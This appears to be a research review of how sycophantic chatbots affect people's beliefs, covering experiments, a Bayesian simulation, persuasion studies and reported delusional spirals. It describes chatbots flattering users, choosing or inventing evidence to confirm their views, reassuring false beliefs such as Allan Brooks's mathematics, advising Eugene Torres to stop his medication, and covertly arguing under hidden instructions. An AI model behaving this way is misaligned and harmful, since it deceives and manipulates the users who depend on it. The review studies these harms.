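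Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. They counted the two groups' rates of finding the rule as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points. That margin is wide for rates of 5.9% and 8.4%, because one chatbot could have been twice as harmful as the other and still have counted as equivalent. The claim is more convincing for confidence, which rose modestly in both groups.

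In the group shown random numbers, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group shown numbers that fit their guesses. People who felt lost may have dropped out, which would make random numbers look more helpful than they were. But dropout can't explain the main result. If a similar share of the random-number group gave no final guess, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule, roughly four times the rate with the default chatbot.

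A more serious limit is that the obvious guesses, as in Wason's original task, are narrower than the rule, and random examples of the rule are good at exposing such guesses. A random set of even numbers will almost always break "increases by 2". But a guess that was too broad, such as "any three numbers", would have fit every set from every version of the chatbot.

Random examples of the truth are also hard to get outside a laboratory. The researchers could supply them because they knew the rule, but nobody has a list of random facts about whether a bicycle shop will succeed. The task took about five minutes, and participants had no reason to care about the answer. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that beliefs about politics or social life might be harder to shift, or easier if chatbots avoid giving offence on those subjects.

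### A simulated conversation

In the experiment, all the sets of numbers were true examples of the rule, and the harm came from how they were selected. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a computer simulation to explore whether selecting true information can cause harm in conversations with chatbots too. Kartik Chandra and three colleagues built the simulation to explain reported cases of delusion after long conversations of this kind.

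The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. The claim is true in the simulation, but she starts out 50% confident in it. In each round she states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points away from it. The chatbot tells her about one of them, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

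An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, making one up if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always in steps of 10%, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how many users at some point became at least 99% certain of the falsehood.

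A user who believes that the chatbot is impartial gives each report a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If she states the false view first and the chatbot is always sycophantic, its reply raises her belief in the falsehood from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to state the same view again, and if she keeps doing so, the next two replies raise her belief to 69% and then 77%. Twelve such replies in a row would make her more than 99% certain.

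This level of false certainty would occur in less than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but it occurred in half of those with a chatbot that is always sycophantic. In the other half, users became just as certain of the truth. Whether users became certain of the false claim or the true one depended on the opinion they first expressed.

Chandra and colleagues also ran a chatbot that made up reports at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It too led some users to false certainty, but always fewer than a sycophantic chatbot that was impartial just as often. False information therefore caused only part of the problem, and the rest came from replies that followed the user's opinion.

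They then tried two remedies, separately and together. One stopped the chatbot from making anything up. The other told the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often.

| | User who thinks the chatbot is impartial | User who knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that may invent evidence | False certainty rises with sycophancy, up to 50% of conversations | Much rarer; above the impartial level when the chatbot is sycophantic 10% to 50% of the time, then declines |
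| Chatbot that reports only true evidence | Rarer than with invention, but still rises with sycophancy | Rarer than for the unsuspecting user; above the impartial level from 20% sycophancy upwards |

### Why true statements can still mislead

In the simulation, a truthful chatbot can mislead by choosing which evidence to report. Suppose the user has just stated the false view. An impartial chatbot would report evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful one can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports that view, which happens 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. A user who leans towards the falsehood will therefore hear true evidence for it more often than against it, and each report in its favour will make her lean further.

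A truthful chatbot can still support the true view more often than the false one. If she states the true view, the chatbot can support it 1 − (2/5)² = 84% of the time. This is why a truthful chatbot leads fewer people to false beliefs than one that can invent support for anything.

Someone who knew that the chatbot always selected evidence in this way could correct for it. If she states the false view and the chatbot supports it, she should use a likelihood ratio of 84/64, or about 1.3, instead of 1.5. If the chatbot doesn't support it, she can conclude that both pieces of evidence went against her, and should cut her odds by more than half. As with an objection from the agreeable chatbot in the earlier example, a lack of support should change her odds more than support does.

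### Why a warning isn't enough

A user who has only a general warning doesn't know which ratio to use. The simulated user starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, and must infer from the replies both how sycophantic the chatbot is and whether the claim is true. On average she does this well. If the chatbot invents support most of the time, she notices that it keeps agreeing with her and stops trusting it, so her confidence in the claim stays near 50%. If it is rarely sycophantic, she learns the truth from it.

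The difficult cases are those in which the chatbot is reliable enough to be worth listening to but sycophantic enough to mislead the user occasionally. In some conversations, its replies will look impartial but, by chance, repeatedly support the falsehood. It is also harder to notice that a chatbot is selecting among true statements than that it is making things up. When the user had been warned, the chatbot that selected true statements produced more false certainty than the one that made things up, probably in part because the user kept listening to it.

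Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing what to investigate, even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The judge's average belief in the defendants' guilt stays correct, but more cases end up just above the threshold for conviction.

Even an ideally rational user who has been warned is at risk, but the risk is small on average. A user who starts at even odds, updates correctly and has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave can become 99% certain of a falsehood at most about one time in 99. The combined likelihood ratio in favour of a falsehood averages 1, so it can't reach 99 more often than that. For the user in the simulation, this limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, so the warning reduced a risk of up to 50% to an average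 of about 1% or less.

Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots. They do, but we can't use the simulation to estimate how many of those people are in danger. The researchers chose plausible values for the strength of the evidence, the number of rounds and the 99% threshold, and report that other choices change the overall rates but not the pattern. Their rough estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time comes from 2025 tests by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, and some newer models are far less sycophantic. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds. A few independent observations would move her beliefs back towards the truth.

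### Do people misjudge the ratio?

In both theories, users become falsely certain mainly because they mistake a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial source. An experiment suggests that many real people don't make this mistake. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, from a set of thirty that included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and working out a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, and before some of the decisions they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

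The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet on questions with a right answer, people who had talked to it were slightly more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations) than people who hadn't. They also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. Some of that added confidence was justified, because the chatbot's slanted replies still contained useful information.

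Conlon and Schwardmann think that people have learned roughly how much chatbots flatter and discount what they read accordingly, so the ratio they apply, in the terms used above, is closer to the true one. Two other findings fit this explanation. On average, the chatbot pulled people away from their first leaning, but less so when the researchers told it to be more sycophantic than usual, as if people had discounted only the amount they were used to. The effect was also weaker among people who used AI less than once a week, who had had less chance to learn how much chatbots flatter.

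Discounting helps only if the reply contains something besides agreement. In this experiment, the chatbot moved people away from their leanings more when it stated more objective facts and raised more opposing considerations. Participants in the number puzzle had only three sets of numbers as evidence, and with the default chatbot even a suspicious participant would have had little evidence against a wrong guess. The shop owner will probably get facts, possibly slanted, if she asks about tax rules or the price of spare parts, but she may get little more than her own idea repeated if she asks what the chatbot thinks of it.

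## What does an agreeable chatbot do to people's beliefs?

Several research teams have had people talk to a chatbot that takes their side and then measured what they believed. On average, people became more confident in their beliefs. The size of the increase depended on the subject and on whether the researchers compared the agreeable chatbot with one that argues back, an ordinary chatbot or no chatbot.

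### Political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people in all. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the four groups in this experiment. One talked to GPT-4o without special instructions, one to a version instructed to validate the person's view, and one to a version that questioned it. The fourth talked about owning dogs and cats.

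Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. A chatbot that questioned people made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These shifts are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the agreeable chatbot would move a supporter of gun control from 80 to about 83. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one.

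The second experiment (1,019 people) moved on to abortion, immigration and universal health care, using GPT-5. The third (1,183 people) added Claude and Gemini and separated the effect of facts from that of flattery. Some of its chatbots gave facts for or against the person's side, while others only validated or challenged the person. When the chatbots gave facts, people whose chatbot agreed with them ended up with more extreme attitudes than people whose chatbot disagreed. Without facts, there was no such difference.

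Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the results of Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, in which the choice of examples seemed to do more harm than praise did. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, though, people were more inclined to rate themselves above average for traits such as intelligence and empathy.

### Personal conflicts

People's views shifted more when the subject was their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, adapted four disputes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had blamed the person asking, but GPT-4o had not. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person asking and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or sided with the forum. In a third, they recalled a real conflict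 of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them.

Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got the agreeable replies and those who got the critical ones.

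| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person in it. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source changed its effect on people's judgement, although people trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

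The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. They may therefore have influenced people partly through what they left out, like the one-sided facts in the political experiments.

These effects are much larger than the political ones, but they measure the difference between an agreeable chatbot and a critical one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that readers often took a neutral reply as approval. The agreeable chatbot may therefore have made people more certain they were right, the critical one may have made them doubt themselves, or both. In the live chats, no outsider judged who was at fault, and some people who felt more in the right may have been right. But the agreeable chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, so its behavior resembled what users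 were getting at the time.

### Wrong ideas about code

Tasks with a right answer make it easier to see whether agreement misleads people. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew basic machine learning to repair two faulty prediction programs, each with four planted errors. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on the program with a chatbot.

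Each student used two GPT-4.1 chatbots, one for each program. One had instructions to validate the student's ideas. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected wrong ideas.

The researchers scored each repaired program on new data, using a scale from 0% for the faulty version to 100% for one with every error fixed. Students averaged 49.29% with the corrective chatbot and 4.78% with the agreeable one. Individual results varied widely, but a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003).

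The students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often. With the agreeable one, they spent 47% of their working time acting on bad advice that confirmed a mistake, compared with 3% for the other. One student asked about a problem that the program didn't have, got code to fix it, and spent several exchanges trying to make the code run.

Before and after each session, the students also rated twelve statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot weakened their wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one had no significant effect on them. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the difference was mostly in how confidently students held their beliefs. The agreeable chatbot did less harm to students who used chatbots a lot in daily life. This is weak evidence, with only 24 people,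 but Conlon and Schwardmann also found that sycophancy affects regular users less.

The experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary chatbot would have helped. A separate model with access to the solutions identified misconceptions in each student's messages and passed them to the chatbot, so the corrective version had information about which ideas were wrong. The researchers also encouraged students to start from their own theories. In pilot sessions, people had asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", which gave the agreeable chatbot nothing to agree with, so the two chatbots behaved alike.

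Correction didn't always work either. One student believed that a program wasn't overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern). When the chatbot explained that it was, the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable for saying so.

### Policy discussions and emails

Two more recent experiments, reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found a much smaller effect. They used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The default persona had no extra instructions. The objective persona was told to put accuracy before agreement, point out weak reasoning, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic persona was told to look for merit in the user's view and raise concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic persona was told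 to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

In the first experiment, 200 Americans each talked with one of the personas about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. The discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. In the second, 198 other people drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from the chatbot. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had helped.

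| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions in which the opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions in which the opinion became stronger | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Discussions in which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average improvement in the email | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Opinions changed about equally often with every persona. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference between personas. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the conversation caused the rise.

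The objective persona made some people doubt themselves. The odds of a fall in confidence were about five times as high as with the default persona, but there were so few cases that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from two to fourteen. The comparison across all four personas just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic persona than with the default, so doubt didn't steadily decrease as the chatbot became more agreeable.

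Counting how often opinions changed also doesn't show which way they moved. Compared with the default, the objective persona moved people towards disagreeing with the proposals. Naveed and Fain point out that this shift didn't necessarily move people towards the truth, or even away from their earlier views.

In the writing experiment, people who got feedback from the objective persona added about 15 words to each email, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but the final emails were about equally good. The task, writing a complaint about headphones, offered few chances to make the kind of mistake that Bo and colleagues' students made, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that it may have been too easy to show a difference.

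### Why the results differ

These experiments contradict one another less than their main findings suggest, because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues and Bo and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with one that told people they were wrong. Naveed and Fain compared their sycophantic personas with a default chatbot that was already very agreeable. In separate tests without human participants, the default took the user's stated side more than 70% of the time, so instructions to be sycophantic could make less difference.

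Two of the teams also had a group that didn't discuss the question with a chatbot. Neither team found that an ordinary chatbot pushed people significantly further in the direction they already favoured. Rathje and colleagues found no significant effect on how extreme people's attitudes were. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the decisions of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Even their extra-sycophantic version didn't drive decisions significantly further apart than no chat did. But Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes to a divisive political issue, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured mostly economic decisions, so we can't infer much from either result about a quarrel with a friend.

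The political experiments increased certainty by four percentage points, which would be only about 0.16 points on Naveed and Fain's five-point confidence scale. With around fifty people per persona, Naveed and Fain could also easily have missed a difference that small. Opinions became stronger in 19% of discussions with their objective persona and in 26% to 28% with the others. They report these figures only descriptively, but the difference is in the same direction as in the larger political experiments.

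The topics also differed in how much people's views could change. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Cheng and colleagues say they asked for ambiguous conflicts so that people's judgements could change. A person who describes such a conflict to a chatbot also supplies nearly all the evidence, whereas someone with a view on abortion has usually heard the arguments before.

Naveed and Fain's personas varied in both warmth and agreement, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Cheng and colleagues did separate them and found that warmth made no difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right. What a chatbot endorses therefore seems to affect people's beliefs more than how warmly it does so.

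### Accuracy and approval

Users can't be relied on to notice the problem, because they tend to like agreeable chatbots. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective persona scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the default scored 4.41 and 4.26. Yet in the tests without human participants, the objective persona was far better at keeping to a correct answer under pressure. Naveed and Fain call this mismatch the accuracy-approval gap.

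The gap doesn't show that people prefer false answers, because the researchers measured accuracy and approval on different sets of questions, and most of what people discussed in the approval set was a matter of opinion. Participants may also have disliked how the objective persona expressed disagreement, even though it was instructed to be respectful.

Other experiments suggest that agreement is part of a chatbot's appeal. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than critical ones. In the experiment that varied tone, participants still rated the agreeable replies higher and were more willing to come back for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most people given a choice picked a sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy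 and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

People also mistake agreement for fairness. Participants in the political experiments saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "honest". Of the 24 students who repaired programs, 17 didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other, and some blamed their poor results on how they had worded their questions.

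People seem to prefer agreement to criticism, but they seem to have little desire for more flattery than chatbots already give them. Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic personas scored significantly higher than the default. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic than usual, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

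The woman planning the bicycle shop therefore can't judge a chatbot's advice by how satisfied she feels with it, just as OpenAI couldn't judge its GPT-4o update by users' approval.

### Reports of delusional spirals

Most of these experiments involved a few minutes of conversation, but the most alarming accounts of agreeable chatbots concern people who used one for days or weeks and came to believe something plainly false. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "delusional spirals" for cases in which the person's and the chatbot's worrying behaviours reinforce each other over time.

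In June 2025 the *New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot encouraged him to think he was trapped in a false world. It also advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to see less of other people. Torres was upset after a break-up at the time, but he and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause him to lose touch with reality.

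Two months later the newspaper reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto. He asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi, and over three weeks of conversation it convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with enormous practical consequences. He asked more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He then asked Google's Gemini, which told him the idea was almost certainly wrong. ChatGPT's reassurances had all come from the same conversation, so Gemini's was the only independent assessment.

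Brooks later sued OpenAI and helped found a support group for people with similar experiences. Michigan Public (2026) reported in January that the group, the Human Line, had around 200 members. The Human Line Project, the organisation behind it, also collects cases. Irish Tech News cites a March 2026 *Guardian* report that these cases came from 22 countries and included 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests. According to Audience Intelligence, a BBC investigation put the number of documented cases at 414.

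### What the cases can show

Case reports are most useful for showing what a chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of people who had been through delusional spirals. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by describing an idea as the kind of thing that becomes worth billions. They often restated and extended what the user had just written, then called the idea unique.

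Chatbots in these conversations also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's belief, as happens in an echo chamber. According to Futurism, when users expressed violent thoughts, which was uncommon, the chatbots actively discouraged them in 16.7% of instances and encouraged or assisted them in 33.3%.

But many of these conversations came from the Human Line Project, which hears mainly from people who suffered harm. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes how the project's founder began by collecting stories on Reddit. Without similar conversations from users who stayed well, we can't tell whether a figure like 37.5% is unusual, since some people may get just as much praise and ignore it.

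It is also hard to tell how much a chatbot contributed to a delusion. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* quotes the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, who thinks serious cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems, but can also occur in people without them. He says they typically involve many hours of use, often at the expense of sleep, food and human company. Lost sleep and isolation could help bring on a delusion, but they can also be early signs of an illness that has already begun, and that illness might be why the person talks to a chatbot all night.

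A case is more informative if the belief changes when the source of support does. Brooks gave up his theory after an outside assessment, which suggests that ChatGPT's reassurance had been sustaining it, but doesn't show what would have happened to him without a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues' simulation shows that agreement could produce false certainty in principle, but not that it did so in any particular person.

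We can't tell from the number of reported cases how common the problem is. ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users. If one adult in 10,000 develops a first psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, a billion users would include 100,000 such people a year, and some of them would be talking to a chatbot when they became ill. A collection of 414 stories isn't enough to tell whether chatbots add to that number. The collection may also leave out most of the people chatbots do harm, since someone who still believes a delusion has no reason to join a support group for people who have recovered from one.

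Data on ordinary use gives a better idea of scale. A study by Anthropic and the University of Toronto of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found rare but concerning cases of "reality distortion", according to a Sky News report quoted by Irish Tech News. The share of conversations affected isn't the same as the share of users affected, because one person whose beliefs are spiraling may account for hundreds of conversations.

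## Do chatbots drive users apart or towards the same answers?

If chatbots repeat users' own views back to them, people who disagree should move further apart the more they use chatbots. There is also a good case that chatbots move users towards the same answers, because most people use one of a few chatbots, whose developers trained them on much the same writing. A hundred people who each ask a different friend a question will hear many answers, but they will read much the same answer if they all ask ChatGPT.

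Chatbots also correct people. Liu and colleagues found that models seldom gave up a correct factual answer when a user stated a false belief, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that a short conversation brought people with opposite leanings closer together. If correction is the main effect, people will move towards common or expert opinion, and a society that relies on chatbots may have too little disagreement.

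### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Believers in a conspiracy theory are a hard test of whether a chatbot can correct its user, because the theory usually gives them a reason to distrust anyone who denies it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, give their evidence for it, and rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, and it responded to each person's specific evidence. The others talked to the model about something unrelated.

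Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64. The effect was still present two months later and appeared even in people with entrenched beliefs. Participants' belief in other conspiracy theories, which they hadn't discussed with the model, also fell. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

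In 2026, *Science* issued a warning about the paper, which it had published. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained extra rows from a coding error and that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the drop still lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who also worked on the Facebook experiment with like-minded sources, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

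Nyhan's experiments are especially useful because Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in most of the other replications. *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. They became less confident in those claims after talking to an AI, and the strongest believers changed most. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, in which belief fell substantially. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. Results on climate change are weaker. In an Australian study described in Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*,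 sceptics' views changed only a little after they talked to ChatGPT, and the changes tended to fade.

In the original experiment, the model had instructions to change people's minds, which a chatbot normally doesn't have. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested how much this mattered by varying one feature of the conversation at a time. The model still changed people's minds when it was told to inform rather than persuade, when people were warned that it would try to persuade them, and when they read a single message instead of having a conversation. It did much worse only when it was told to persuade without evidence or arguments.

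Most of the groups were too small to detect anything less than a halving of the effect, so the researchers could have missed smaller reductions. The model told to inform people still had instructions to supply counterarguments, so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot would do if a believer simply asked it to explain the theory.

Chatbots can also persuade people of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. Belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it, and the truthful side was not consistently more persuasive. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2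 almost always refused to promote them. Whether a persuasive chatbot draws people towards expert opinion therefore depends on how its developers built it.

### Chatbots that argue about politics

A chatbot arguing for one side of a political question can move people further than champion debaters can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters moved people 8.3 points further towards the side they were arguing than a non-political chat did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, or about 13 points in all.

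In this experiment and a second one combined, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, coached debaters did as well as the AI. This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which the effect depended on facts.

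In these experiments, the researchers chose what participants talked about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups for the next eight weeks.

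One group had a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary version, and at the end one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
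|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the side argued (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift among people who had opposed basic income | 0.057 | 0.22 |
| Shift among people who had supported it | 0.022 | 0.42 |
| Shift on a proposal to pay $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. Covert argument had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But people who did see the argument shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and those whose usual conversations gave the chatbot more chances to make it shifted no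 further than the rest. A passing mention seems to persuade people far less than a conversation about the subject.

The chatbot argued against each person's own view, so successful persuasion would have brought supporters and opponents of basic income closer together. One open conversation narrowed the gap between the two groups by about 0.64 standard deviations, and eight weeks of covert argument narrowed it by about 0.08 (each figure is the sum of the two groups' shifts).

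People with the covert version were also slightly more likely to call the platform biased, and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushes users away from their views may lose some of those users, whereas people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them.

The persuasive models in all these experiments had instructions to take a side. Chatbots in ordinary use mostly don't, with exceptions such as Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Without such instructions, a chatbot takes much of its direction from the user. The experiments show that chatbots could move people towards the same views if instructed to, but not what happens by default. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is so far no evidence of models persuading people outside such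 studies as effectively as they can in them.

### How similar are the answers?

Even without trying to persuade anyone, a chatbot could draw people together by giving them all the same information. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied that information is. They questioned 27 AI systems about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and worded the request in 200 ways for each topic. They then broke the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated

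diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. A model that made 100 different claims equally often would score 100. A model that made only two claims, one of them 90% of the time, would score about 1.4, because readers would nearly always see the same one.

Every system scored lower for diversity than a Google search, for which the researchers used up to 40 web pages per topic. GPT-5 came closest, with an average of 2,621 compared with 3,110 for search, which makes it about 16% less diverse. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) puts GPT-5's shortfall at 18.7% or more, but 18.7% is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger than the scores indicate, because the researchers' method underestimated the diversity of search.

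The answers from most model families have become more diverse since late 2022. Giving models web pages to draw on raised the average diversity score from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

These scores describe what a whole population would see, since hardly anyone reads forty web pages on a topic or asks about it in 200 ways. They are therefore a good measure of whether people are getting the same information. But they count false claims as well as true ones, so some of the extra variety in search may come from false claims. The requests also took forms such as "write me an essay about" a topic, which don't indicate what the user believes.

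Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) similarly found, in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, that leading models often repeated a few standard answers to questions that had many valid ones.

People who use different products may still get different information. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries to five systems and compared the 100 websites that each cited most. GPT-4o mini with web search and ordinary Google results had about 40 of these sites in common, or 25% of all the sites on either list.

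Huang and colleagues use the term "answer bubbles" for these differences, which users can't see unless they try another system. Unlike an echo chamber, an answer bubble depends on which product people use rather than what they believe. The answers may differ less than the sources, because many websites repeat the same facts.

The systems also removed signs of doubt. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers without web search and 1.5% with it, and 1.0% of the AI summaries in Google's search results. If many people read the same answer with the doubts removed, they may agree more firmly than the evidence justifies.

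### Existing plans and new ones

Chatbots that favor what is already common could also make people's choices more alike. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study that put more than 7,500 questions to 11 models, using nearly 55,000 prompts in all, about choices that affect the climate, such as cars, recipes, home heating and public policy. When the question was whether to proceed with a plan, the models' answer was yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new.

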